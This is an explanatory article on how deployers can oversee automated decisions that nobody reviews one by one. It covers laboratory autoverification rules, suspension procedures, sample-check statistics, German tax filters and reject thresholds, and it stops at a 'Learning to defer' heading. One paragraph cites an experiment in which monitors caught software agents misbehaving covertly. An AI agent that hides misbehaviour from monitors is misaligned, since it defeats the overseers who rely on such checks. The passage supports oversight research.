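# Human oversight of low-stakes automated decisions: what "clear mechanisms for intervention" require in practice

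## Automated decisions that nobody reviews one by one

An automated decision system is software whose output takes effect on a person or a case without anyone having to approve it. Such systems release medical test results, assess tax returns, renew prescriptions and block card payments, often without any staff member looking at the individual decision. The software can be very simple, such as a set of fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers rule-based systems as well as those that use machine learning.

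Case-by-case review, in which a person checks each decision before it takes effect, requires staff and time, so organisations tend to keep it for decisions where a mistake would be serious. A low-stakes decision is, roughly, one where a single error does small and reversible harm, though people disagree about which decisions qualify. Policies commonly allow these decisions to be automated provided there are "clear mechanisms for intervention", but seldom specify the mechanisms.

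In a hypothetical hospital laboratory, an analyser tests blood from a patient who has been tired for months for ferritin, which indicates the body's iron stores. Software compares the result with limits that the laboratory's staff set in advance. If the result is within those limits, the software reports it to the doctor as normal, without a person checking it. Laboratories call this autoverification. It works well for most patients, and they get their results sooner.

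Suppose someone entered the lower limit as 3 instead of 30. Patients with low iron stores get a "normal" result, their doctors look elsewhere for the cause of their tiredness, and the patients stay tired. Nobody complains, because a wrong "normal" looks the same as a right one. To fix this, someone would first have to notice the error. That person would then need the authority to switch off the automation, another way to send out results in the meantime, and a list of the patients who have already received wrong results.

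### What the policies ask for

Phrases like "clear mechanisms for intervention" are common in official policy texts. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an agreement among mostly wealthy countries, has called since its 2024 revision for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Overriding changes an output, repairing fixes the system that produced it, and decommissioning takes the system out of use.

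Australia's wording has become a little more practical. The Australian Government's *The 10 guardrails*, part of a voluntary standard, asked organisations to enable "human control or intervention mechanisms as needed" over a system's life. The government replaced the guardrails with *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), which asks organisations to document who is accountable for human oversight and intervention, and to train the people responsible for operating, controlling or terminating each system. Allens' *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), a law firm's summary of the new guidance, also lists "human override points" and alternative pathways that keep critical functions going if the system malfunctions.

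A deployer (the organisation that uses a system, as distinct from the one that built it) could agree with all of this and still not know what to install. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is more exact, defining intervention as overriding, suspending or disregarding an automated output. The EDPS accepts that lower-risk processing may justify lighter approaches, so long as the deployer defines and documents its oversight in every case, but it leaves the deployer to decide how light that oversight should be.

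### The case, the running system and the rules

Intervention here means any human act that changes an outcome or the system. It can target a single case, the system while it runs, or the system's rules. It is easy to provide for one of these and forget the others, and the ferritin laboratory shows why that matters. Suppose it runs 200 ferritin tests a day, one result in twenty falls between the mistaken limit and the correct one, and the fault lasts ten days. By then, 100 patients have a wrong "normal" result.

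Suppose one of these patients goes back to the doctor, who distrusts the result and treats the patient for low iron anyway. This is an override, in which a person sets aside the system's output, or a warning it gives, in a single case. The doctor might instead ask a senior scientist at the laboratory to look at the sample again. This would be a human review, in which a person re-examines one decision after the fact, usually on request. If the scientist is unsure and takes the case to the head of the laboratory, that is escalation, which means passing a case from the system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. Each of these can fix the error for one patient, but the other ninety-nine still have the wrong result, and the software will add ten more tomorrow.

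To stop the ten a day, the laboratory has to suspend automatic release for all or part of the system, so that those cases go to people. In its checklist, the EDPS calls the power to do this "stop-the-line" authority, a term from manufacturing, and says operators should be able to use it when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. Blood samples keep arriving during a suspension, so the laboratory needs a fallback process for handling them. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests moving to a manual process, or to a hybrid one in which a person checks what the software has processed, and agreeing how long the arrangement will run so that developers have time to fix the fault. If the laboratory no longer employs enough people to check results by hand, it cannot practically suspend automatic release.

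The third target is the rule itself. Changing the 3 to 30 makes every later result right, but the 100 patients who already have their results still need a look-back, in which the laboratory finds and corrects earlier decisions affected by a newly discovered fault. The laboratory can do this only if it recorded which limits it used for each result.

All of this assumes that somebody found the fault. The laboratory could have looked for it with a sample check, in which staff fully examine a random share of decisions, including ones that seem unremarkable, to estimate how often the system errs. A sample check changes nothing by itself, but it gives people a reason to use the other powers.

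### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject describes the human role by its position relative to a "loop". In AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a human in the loop approves each decision before anyone acts on it, while humans on the loop monitor the system's behaviour and outputs in real time. A diagram from the American Medical Informatics Association adds a third position, out of the loop, in which the AI decides and acts "without human review".

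*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low ones. Its example of low risk is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and flags a report for a person when it cannot code the report or the seriousness is in doubt. The paper also uses "human in command" for people who keep ultimate authority over a system, however autonomously it runs.

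These terms are loosely defined. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* describes human-in-the-loop as "widely endorsed but poorly defined". That description concerns clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals warnings or advice about a particular patient, but it applies equally to the ferritin laboratory. Nobody there approves results, so nobody is in the loop. If a scientist has a screen of outgoing results open, perhaps someone is on the loop. If the scientist goes to lunch, the same system seems to be out of the loop, although the head of the laboratory can still turn it off.

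*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the person's role by causation instead of position, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a necessary link in the process, and the role is constitutive, like a gate. If the decision comes out anyway, but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden it, the person stands outside the process, and the role is corrective, like a switch. An older scale of automation has one level at which a computer acts if the human approves, and a next level at which it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux consider it a different kind of role, because the computer now acts unless the human objects.

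Requiring a person to approve every decision doesn't guarantee useful oversight. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case, but does so without reading it, oversees nothing. Britain's parliamentary human rights committee reached a similar view in September 2026, finding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). Crick, a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need real permission and practical power to act on their own judgement in the time they have.

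Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks. An overseer always has a corrective role. The same person may also approve individual decisions before they take effect, but the two roles conflict because it is hard to keep a critical distance from a process one is busy running. Removing case-by-case approval therefore need not remove oversight, and a good way to stop or correct the system may protect people better than careless approval of each decision.

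A switch can work at different moments, though. Baum and Laux call a correction synchronous if the person can act before the output takes effect. This includes holding a batch of results overnight for a supervisor to review. An asynchronous correction comes from periodic inspection, such as a weekly audit, and changes how the system behaves from then on. An anticipatory correction consists of limits that people set beforehand and can revise with experience. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in, although a person can adjust in advance how readily it brakes.

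Because the ferritin laboratory releases results within seconds, it can oversee them only through audits and limits. Both act on the process as a whole, and neither can change a decision that has already taken effect. Baum and Laux's scheme therefore has no obvious place for a patient who has already been wrongly told that their result is normal. This is hardly a fault in their paper, which set out to classify human involvement while a system runs, but anyone who automates low-stakes decisions will have to deal with such patients.

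### The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) is the fullest official attempt to say what oversight requires. The Assembly, a worldwide forum of data protection authorities, adopted it that September. Canada's privacy commissioner submitted the text with co-sponsors including authorities from Argentina and South Korea, and the US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The resolution's recommendations are not binding.

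It distinguishes human oversight from human review, which people often confuse. Oversight happens throughout the decision-making process and, in the widest sense, includes all the ways people supervise a system and can change what it does. Review comes after a decision and gives the person affected a chance to put their side. Review is one part of oversight, so a deployer that offers only an appeal form has not covered the rest.

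The Assembly lists six considerations that may decide whether oversight is meaningful. Overseers need effective control, and must feel able to use it without fear of repercussions. They need to know whether their job is to assess a decision already made, to accept or reject a recommendation, or to treat the output as one input among many. They need expertise in the field and an understanding of the system's limits. They also need to understand automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of any output, in place of one's own judgement. They need enough time, a reasonable workload, usable information and colleagues to consult. The organisation should judge overseers on how diligently they did the task, whatever the outcome of the decision, and remain accountable for that outcome itself.

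The remaining consideration, timing, is the one that causes problems for automatic release. The Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if recourse comes only after a person has felt the effects of the decision. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out many low-stakes systems, because they are used for their speed.

The Assembly concedes that meaningful human oversight "may not be possible" in some circumstances, for instance where a system makes too many decisions too quickly for anyone to realistically monitor each one. It says organisations should then consider other means, such as analysing samples of decisions. That concession covers the ferritin laboratory and most systems like it, but it is only one sentence long and doesn't specify how large a sample should be or what should happen when the sample contains errors.

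### Four views and the questions between them

Four views of what should fill that gap recur in the literature, and the resolution gives some support to each. The first is that people should keep the power to stop the system, and should check samples of its decisions so they know when to stop it. The second is that the system should pass doubtful cases to a person and handle the rest alone. The Global Privacy Assembly suggests something similar for decisions above a certain degree of risk. The third is that the people affected should be able to ask for a human review. The fourth, more sceptical view is that human oversight cannot make up for a poor system, so effort should go into deciding whether to use the system at all and into building it well. The Assembly accepts this for systems that are badly designed or misapplied.

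Staff time is limited, and more hours on appeals leave fewer for sample checks, so a deployer can't fully satisfy everyone. It therefore matters which view is right on each of the four questions where they disagree.

One question is when a decision counts as low-stakes. A late iron diagnosis is a small harm to one patient, but the harm may not be small when a single typing error delays the diagnosis for a hundred. Another question is whether people catch the system's mistakes in the cases they review. Passing doubtful cases to a person achieves little if that person nearly always accepts the system's output. Those who rely on appeals and look-backs also have to show that later correction repairs the harm, which it may do for a blocked payment but not for months of untreated illness. And somebody has to answer for a decision no person made, whether that is the scientist who set the limit,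 the head of the laboratory who let the software run, or the company that sold it.

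## The first view: keep the power to stop the system, and check samples

Software applies the same rule to every case, so its mistakes tend to come in batches, as with the mistyped ferritin limit. Staff can find such a fault by reading through the list of limits or properly rechecking a few random results, which takes far less work than approving each result as it comes. People who hold the first view therefore want staff to supervise the system rather than review individual cases.

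Volume is a large part of the argument. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that software at Kingmed, a Chinese laboratory company, sends out about 80,000 reports a day without anyone checking them. Spending even ten seconds on each report, too little for a proper check, would occupy 28 full-time staff. Jin and colleagues add that people who verify results by hand are prone to inertia and errors of judgement. A person who rechecks twenty results a day can spend a quarter of an hour on each, and can include ordinary-looking results that no complaint or warning would bring up.

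Medical laboratories illustrate this view well because they have detailed written rules for when software may release a result and how staff can stop it. Many build on CLSI's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006), a guideline from a body that writes laboratory standards. CLSI no longer updates the guideline but keeps it in its library as technically valid.

### How software decides what to release

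*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a typical set of rules at a Turkish university hospital whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software checks each result against all the rules at once. If a result breaks any of them, the software sends it to a specialist and names the rule.

Some rules concern the equipment. Laboratories regularly run control samples to check that an analyser still measures correctly, and automatic release stops if the results drift too far. It also stops when the analyser detects a clotted sample or a mechanical fault.

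Other rules concern the number itself. The Turkish hospital starts from the range it expects in healthy people and, for most tests, widens it by the measurement error it tolerates. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, instead used several years of thyroid results from a large Beijing hospital. After consulting hormone specialists, they chose the range that covered 99% of those results. For TSH, the hormone that drives the thyroid, the software could release anything from 0.151 to 8.456 units. Limits like these mostly test whether a number is believable. An ill patient's result can therefore go out automatically, which is fine so long as the number is right and a doctor reads it.

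A further rule, the delta check, compares the result with the patient's previous one. Both hospitals calculate how much change to allow with the same formula:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CVA² + CVI²)

RCV, the reference change value, is the largest percentage change that the software accepts without a person. CVA is the random variation of the measurement and CVI is the natural variation within one person, both as percentages. Z is 1.96 if the laboratory wants ordinary variation to stay within the limit 95% of the time. The formula includes √2 because the old result varies as well as the new one. For TSH, Gao and colleagues give a CVA of 7.1% and a CVI of 21.2%, so the RCV is about 62%. The software would therefore accept a rise in TSH from 2.0 to 3.2, but not a rise from 2.0 to 3.5.

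The laboratory also has to decide how old a previous result may be. Gao and colleagues chose 60 days, partly because their patients typically came back after 58 days and partly because a common thyroid drug takes up to six weeks to leave the body. A new patient has no previous result, so the delta check can't be used and only the other rules apply.

The last group of rules flags combinations of results that make no sense. Direct bilirubin is one part of total bilirubin, so it can't be larger than the total. Very high potassium with low calcium suggests that an additive from another sample tube has contaminated the blood. Gao and colleagues wrote ten rules of this kind for thyroid hormones. In a week, the rules stopped 75 of 5,668 specimens, and the specialists agreed that all 75 needed a person's attention.

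How much the software releases depends on whether one counts individual results or whole tubes. In Beijing it released 75.2% of specimens over three months, and 77.8% after staff loosened three limits that they found needlessly strict. The median time to report a result fell from 122.1 minutes to 88.6. Çinpolat's software released 71% of individual results but only 21% of tubes, because one tube of blood usually serves several tests and a single doubtful result is enough to require a person's review. If each result passes 71% of the time, independently of the others, every result from a tube with four or five tests will pass about one time in five. The software saved a modest 6 minutes on emergency tests and 12 on routine ones. Ferritin was among the tests that it released least often, at 49%.

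### Earning automatic release and losing it

Kingmed's technicians had set 25,487 rules by the time of Jin and colleagues' study, and with that many rules, someone will eventually make the ferritin laboratory's mistake. Kingmed therefore tests every new rule on real reports. Each new rule is labelled "pending verification". When it applies to a report, the screen shows a purple block and a technician records whether the rule worked as intended. The software deletes a rule that fails this check within ten days. Technicians can't edit rules, so to change one they have to write a new rule and test it.

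Jin and colleagues tracked 833 rules for 30 tests, and 51 of the rules failed. Human error accounted for 63.3% of the failures. One rule never produced a warning because somebody had typed a letter in the wrong case.

Rules that work as intended can still leave something out, so at first a person issues every report. Each time the rules pass a report and the reviewer issues it unchanged, the software adds one to the count for each test on it. The laboratory sets a target for each test, such as 3,000 or 5,000, depending on how complicated the test is to review. The software releases a report automatically only when every test on it has reached its target.

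A test can lose this status. If a reviewer changes a result that the rules had passed, the software prompts them for a reason. If the reason is that a rule misfired, a rule was missing or someone had set a value badly, the count resets to zero and automatic release stops. A change made for any other reason doesn't affect the count.

The scheme found that six of the 30 tests needed new rules or different settings. The limits for urea were too wide, a milder form of the ferritin mistake. For cortisol, a hormone that rises and falls during the day, no rule took account of when the nurse had drawn the blood. Kingmed's method is also unusual in tying a discovered error directly to a stop. The software acts on the reviewer's answer, so nobody has to call a meeting to decide whether one bad result is enough to justify stopping.

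It depends heavily on the reviewers, though. They see a green barcode on every report that the rules have passed, and a reviewer who trusts the barcode adds one to the count without checking anything. Once a test has earned automatic release, reviewers no longer routinely see its green reports, so the test can lose its status only if somebody has another reason to reopen one. Jin and colleagues report over 3.5 million automatic reports since 2019 with no clinical complaints. That is good evidence against wildly wrong results, which doctors would notice, but much weaker evidence against plausible results wrongly reported as normal. China's recommended standard for autoverification partly closes this gap by having laboratories repeat the comparison between people and software every year, for at least ten working days and/or 5,000 reports.

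### What ISO 15189 requires

ISO 15189 is the international standard for medical laboratories. Clause 7.4.1.5 of its 2022 edition covers the automated selection, review, release and reporting of results. PJLA's *ISO 15189:2022 Working Document* (2023), a checklist that an accreditation body wrote for its assessors, breaks the clause into four requirements:

- (a) The laboratory specifies and approves its criteria for automatic release. The staff responsible for authorising results understand the criteria and can easily look them up.
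- (b) The laboratory validates and approves the criteria before use and reviews them regularly. It verifies them again after any change to the reporting system that could stop them working properly and put patients at risk.
- (c) Staff can identify the results that the software picked out for manual review. Where appropriate, they can also retrieve when this happened, when someone reviewed the result and who it was.
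- (d) The laboratory rapidly suspends the automation when necessary.

This is much more specific than "clear mechanisms for intervention". A laboratory that validated its limits before using them would have a good chance of catching the 3 that should have been a 30. But the records in (c) concern the results that the software held back, and the clause doesn't require anyone to recheck a sample of the results it released. The clause also doesn't specify how fast "rapid" is. A separate clause of the standard, 7.6.4, covers the fallback. It requires the laboratory to plan how it will keep working when its information systems fail or are down, and the plan must include the automated selection and reporting of results. PJLA's assessors also check that the laboratory has a procedure for telling doctors about late results, based on how much the delay matters to the patient.

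### Stopping the system and starting it again

FHS's *Autoverification Rapid Suspension Process* (2017) turns requirement (d) into instructions for a group of hospitals in and around Tacoma, Washington. A technician who notices a problem with an analyser, a test or the software alerts the senior technician on duty. Staff at the bench then have a choice of places to stop automatic release, and they tell the manager as soon as possible.

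| Where | How staff stop automatic release | How much stops |
|---|---|---|
| The analyser | Remove the reagent, bypass the test, cut the link to the laboratory's computer system, or press the emergency stop | One test, or everything on the machine |
| The middleware, which passes results from the analysers to the laboratory's computer system | Press stop for one analyser or one department's console, or press the general stop button | Anything from one analyser to all traffic through the middleware |
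| The laboratory's computer system | Pick the analyser and the test, click "Suspend" and give a reason. Supervisors can also disable automatic release in the settings | Chosen tests, or a whole analyser |

The choice affects patients because removing the reagent stops the laboratory from producing any results for that test, while clicking "Suspend" in the computer system lets the analyser carry on and holds its results for a person. All technicians can use this button, which makes it the most practical option. FHS's instructions also list another program, "DI", but its row contains two question marks and no steps.

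Pressing a button doesn't prove that anything has stopped, so FHS's staff run samples through the analyser and check that the results stay in the queue. They record the sample numbers and what happened to each. Kaiser Permanente's *Suspension of Autoverification for IRIS IQ200 and Remisol*, a procedure that took effect in the health-care company's Southern California laboratories in October 2017, is more specific about which sample to use. For the urine analyser, staff take a sample they know to be negative and register it under a test record, so that the result can't end up in a real patient's file. A known negative is a good choice because the rules would normally release it, whereas an odd result would stay in the queue whether or not the stop had worked.

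Automatic release at FHS then stays off until the department manager or laboratory director orders a restart, after which staff run samples again to confirm that it works. At Kaiser Permanente, only managers and lead scientists may restart it in the middleware. It makes sense to let many people stop a system but only a few restart it, because a needless stop adds some hours of manual work, while a premature restart sends out more wrong results. Kaiser Permanente's staff, however, need a manager's log-in to stop the urine analyser and the manager's workstation to stop the middleware, which could make either harder to stop at night.

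Kaiser Permanente's instructions also seem to contain a copying error. Under them, staff confirm that the urine analyser has restarted by checking that results "are not auto released", which is the test for a stop. Anyone who followed this exactly would conclude that a system that was still off had restarted. Rehearsing the procedure once would probably have exposed the mistake.

The power to stop the system is useful only if something prompts staff to use it. Kaiser Permanente's list of reasons for stopping includes control samples that keep failing, a broken instrument, a failed calibration, a bad reagent and anything else that might affect the instrument's results, such as a hot laboratory. In the ferritin laboratory, the measurements are right and only the limit is wrong, so nothing on the list would lead anyone to stop the system. FHS does better, because its staff can give "Problem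 with Auto Verification Program" as their reason, but they would still have to find the problem first.

Neither organisation spells out its fallback. Both already send some results to people, so a suspension presumably puts the rest in the same queue. Gao and colleagues' laboratory handled about 620 thyroid specimens a day during its three months of routine use, and the software held back roughly 150 of them. With automatic release off, staff would have had to review all 620, about four times their usual load. In Çinpolat's laboratory, the number of tubes to review would rise less because staff already look at four in five, but they would have more results to check on each tube.

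The more results a system releases, the harder it is for a laboratory to do without it. The laboratory can reduce the disruption by suspending only the affected test, which FHS's "Suspend" button allows, or by having staff review urgent samples first and warn doctors that the rest will be late. It should also work out beforehand how many results its staff can review in a day. If they can review 300 and the suspended tests produce 620, the backlog will grow by 320 results a day, and someone will be under pressure to restart the system before anyone has fixed it.

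### How many results to check

Before putting their system into routine use, Gao and colleagues tried it for five days under real conditions. It passed 4,540 of 5,913 specimens. Two senior technologists rechecked about one in thirty of those, 151 results picked at random, and found no errors. (The paper's methods section describes a review of every result in the trial, but the findings cover only samples.)

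With no errors in 151 checks, the technologists could rule out error rates above roughly 2% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. If a share p of all released results is wrong, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and n at 151, that chance is about 5%. The true rate may well have been far lower. But the laboratory went on to release 43,224 specimens automatically in three months, and an error rate of 2% would have meant about 860 specimens with wrong results.

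The same formula gives the number of checks that a laboratory needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error:

| Share of released results that are wrong | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A handy shortcut is to divide three by the error rate. For 0.1%, that gives 3,000.

Random checks would work fairly well in the ferritin laboratory, where the fault affects one result in twenty. Four checks a day would have a 19% chance of finding the fault on the first day and an 87% chance within ten days, by which time about 100 patients would have had a wrong result. Twenty checks a day would reach 87% in two days, after about 20 patients had had a wrong result. The checker would need to compare each result with the correct limit from the laboratory's documents, because using the limit in the software would repeat the mistake.

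Sampling is a slow way to find rare faults. At four checks a day, a laboratory would need about two years to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one result in a thousand. Going faster would take a lot of staff time each day. When Kingmed's staff compared their own judgement with the software's on 3,000 hepatitis B reports, the comparison took 240 hours, or just under five minutes a report. Jin and colleagues don't justify the target of 3,000 with statistics, but it matches the number in the table for an error rate of 0.1%. If the reviewers really looked at each report, finding no errors in 3,000 is respectable evidence that the rate is below that. To rule out an error rate of 0.01%, a laboratory would need to check ten times as many.

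Random samples can also miss a fault that affects a small group. In Gao and colleagues' study, 96.7% of specimens came from adults, and the laboratory set no separate limits for children, although young children naturally have higher levels of one of the hormones. A random sample of 151 would include about five children. Even if the rules were wrong for one child in five, there would be about a one in three chance that all five results were fine. A laboratory that worries about children has to check extra specimens from children, and the same goes for any other small group that the rules may not fit.

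Invented cases also help because staff can make them as difficult as they like. Gao and colleagues built 503 simulated patients, including three with interference that distorts a thyroid test, and checked that the software stopped the 307 it was supposed to stop. The laboratory in Turkey added substances to real samples because they were not extreme enough. Such cases cover only problems that somebody has thought of, so they can supplement a random sample but not replace it.

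The checkers also need a clear definition of an error. During the Beijing trial, staff sampled one in ten of the 1,373 specimens that the software had held back and concluded that every hold in the sample was correct. In the later three months, they checked 381 held specimens and found that 36 had been held only because a result had crossed one of the limits, some of which they then decided were too strict. If the software had been overcautious that often all along, the chance of finding no such cases in the first sample would be about one in a million, so the checkers had most likely changed what they counted as an error.

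It makes sense to write down the standard before checking starts. The ICO expects organisations to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the error they will tolerate, to log each time a reviewer overrides the system and why, and to report the results to senior management. It also suggests that manual reviews should begin when accuracy falls below the acceptable level. Without this link between sampling and intervention, staff may agree that there are too many errors and still leave the system running unchanged.

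### Germany's random tax cases

German tax offices supervise income tax assessment in much the same way but on a much larger scale, and they must by law check a random sample. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), an audit by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the public spending watchdog of Rhineland-Palatinate, describes the process. A program searches each tax return for signs that the state might lose money, such as an item the taxpayer has never declared before or a figure very different from last year's. If it finds none, the office can send out the tax notice without any official having read the return, as section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code permits. If it finds any, it lists the points that need checking, and officials normally deal with only those.

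Taxpayers can also get a person involved. Section 150(7) of the Code entitles them to a field on the return for anything they think an official should look at, and section 155(4) treats an entry there as a reason for an official to handle the case. This helps taxpayers who know their circumstances are unusual, but it doesn't address mistakes that a taxpayer hasn't noticed or doesn't want corrected.

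The random sample is there for those cases. Section 88(5) lets tax authorities use a risk filter only if officials comprehensively examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases. Officials must also review the cases the filter picks out and be able to pick out others themselves, and the authorities must regularly check that the filter works. They may keep its details secret where publication could jeopardise the lawfulness or consistency of taxation. This is understandable, since publishing the details would help people evade the filter, but outsiders can't inspect the rules and have to rely on the authorities' own checks. Section 88(5) doesn't set a sample size or an error rate at which the authorities would have to switch the filter off.

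Rhineland-Palatinate's tax administration set the sample at 3% of cases, then cut it to 2% from the 2018 tax year, in line with the other states. The state's tax offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so a 2% sample would be about 26,000. This is very large by the standards of the table above, and enough to find an error that affects one return in several thousand.

The auditors visited four tax offices to see how officials handled the random sample, and examined 488 of its assessments. They found that officials had handled 293 of them (60%) inadequately. Officials had set the tax too low by a net total of more than €175,000, or about €360 per case examined, and had not properly examined almost €2.1 million of income and other amounts that determine the tax. They had asked for further information in only one case in five. Even when a claim looked doubtful, they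 hadn't made simple checks, such as on the distance between the taxpayer's home and workplace.

The 60% figure includes cases in which an official had failed to clarify the facts, whether or not the tax turned out to be correct, so it is not the share of tax notices that were wrong. The four offices also may not represent the whole state. A more serious problem for the first view is that the auditors saw no difference, in breadth or depth, between how officials checked the random cases and how they checked cases where they only had to work through the program's list. Random cases are meant to reveal what the program misses. If officials check only the items the program flags, they will find only the problems it already flagged, and the statistics will make the program look better than it is.

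Those statistics affect the whole country, because joint working groups of the federal and state governments use results from the random cases to adjust the national filter. The auditors also found that in almost 40% of the cases they examined, the taxpayer's original figures had been entered into the computer incorrectly, and officials had not marked their own changes. They noted that their colleagues in Bavaria and Berlin had found similar problems.

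The state's tax administration replied that it had since trained its staff, and that officials had handled most of the audited cases before the training. It said officials were now changing more of the randomly selected cases, which it took as a sign of improvement, and promised to review its instructions on how thorough the checks should be. The auditors had asked for precise instructions that require officials to examine these cases in full, set no minimum amount for checking, and forbid accepting a claim merely because it sounds plausible. They also wanted section heads to sign off the random cases. The tax administration refused because this did not fit a national sign-off scheme then in preparation. It also rejected the criticism of how it evaluated the filter.

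The main dispute in Bavaria became whether training is enough. Bavaria's audit court, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, found in its *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022) that the data for checking the filter still had considerable defects eleven years after the filter was introduced. Officials used their discretion over the random cases very differently, and attempts to improve matters by raising awareness had failed. The auditors recommended considering dedicated quality assurance teams, which North Rhine-Westphalia already had.

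The auditors' follow-up, Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), reports that Bavaria's finance ministry decided against the teams in November 2022, saying there was no evidence from across the states that they improved the work. The auditors pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so there was little reason to expect evidence from across the states. A committee of the state parliament asked the ministry for concrete measures. In November 2024 the ministry reported that it had discussed the random cases at a meeting of senior staff and in several training courses, to make the tax offices more aware of the issue. The auditors considered their concerns largely met, although they had written two years earlier that raising awareness had failed. Their follow-up contains no new figures on how carefully officials examine the random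 cases.

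## The second view: have the system pass doubtful cases to a person

Laboratory software and tax filters already send some cases to people. On the second view, choosing these cases well is the most useful thing a deployer can do, because reviewing a correct decision does not change the outcome.

Social media companies have very little staff time per decision. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. To see every post, each reviewer would have to get through four million a month, or about seven a second during working hours.

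Even an organisation that could review every case might do better to review only those flagged as doubtful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports an experiment by Kale and colleagues on software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks step by step. When people looked only at cases an automated monitor had flagged, oversight caught about 15% more of the bad behaviour than when they spread their attention over every case. Both arrangements raised false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. The experiment concerned agents that misbehaved covertly, and Jarmak warns against expecting the same gain in ordinary software work.

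### When to hand over a case

The usual rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), in which Chow worked out when a program that recognises patterns should decline to answer. It compares the cost of a review with the cost of the error that the review might prevent. Suppose a wrong decision costs 200, a review costs 4, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If p is the chance that the system's decision is wrong, releasing the decision costs 200p on average. A review is therefore worthwhile when

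200p > 4, or p > 2%.

In general, the system should hand over a case when p, the probability of an error, is greater than R/E, where R is the cost of a review and E is the cost of an error. Because only the ratio matters, a laboratory that can't put a price on several months of tiredness can instead ask whether it would have staff review fifty results to prevent one wrong one. If so, its threshold should be 2% or lower.

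Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only a share s of them, a review costs R and still leaves an expected loss of p(1 − s)E. The system should then hand over a case when

pE > R + p(1 − s)E, which simplifies to p > R/(sE).

If reviewers catch half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 4%. If they also wrongly change 1% of correct decisions, at the same cost of 200 each, the threshold rises to about 5.9%. A deployer that doesn't know how accurate its reviewers are can't work out which cases to send them.

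*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies Chow's rule to a yes-or-no question. If a review is considered a fifth as bad as an error, the program answers yes when the chance of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and sends everything in between to a person. The program only has to put each case on the correct side of each threshold, so it doesn't need an exact probability: 88% and 96% lead to the same answer.

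One system may need different thresholds for different results. In the ferritin laboratory, a wrong "normal" might cost 200 because the patient goes untreated, while a wrong "low" might cost 20 because the doctor orders a second test. If reviewers catch every error, they should see "normal" results with more than a 2% chance of being wrong, but "low" results only when that chance exceeds 20%.

### Where the probabilities come from

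Fixed rules don't produce a probability, but staff can estimate one from past reviews. If 30 of the last 1,000 results held by a rule were wrong, p is about 3% for that rule. Holding those results is worthwhile if the threshold is 2%, but not if it is 4%. Models that learn from data usually give a confidence score with each answer, which the deployer can compare with the threshold.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to distrust a model's answer. A case is ambiguous if the available information doesn't settle it. For example, a ferritin result of 31 is ambiguous when the limit is 30, because the same sample might measure 29 next time. A case is novel if it is unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a child's blood sample when the model was trained only on adults' samples.

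Confidence scores are better at picking out ambiguous cases than unfamiliar ones, because a model can be very confident about a case unlike any in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data before the model handles it. A deployer can add one to an existing system, though a filter that shares no information with the model can't learn from the model's mistakes.

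Chow's rule also depends on calibration, which means that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. In a calibrated system, about 1% of the decisions with a stated 1% chance of error are wrong. If 5% of them are actually wrong, software with a 2% threshold still releases them. For 1,000 such cases, the errors cost 10,000, while careful reviews would have cost 4,000. Software that overstates its chance of error fills the queue with cases that don't need a person.

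Theorists still treat Chow's rule as the optimum, as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) does, but its weak point in practice is the probabilities it uses. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when those probabilities are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and reviews, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that good probabilities are especially hard to get from deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI.

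Staff can check calibration by grouping past decisions by their stated confidence and counting how many in each group were wrong. They have to include decisions the system released, or they will learn only about the doubtful ones. They should repeat the check when the software or the mix of cases changes. Small groups need separate checks too.

### Learning to defer

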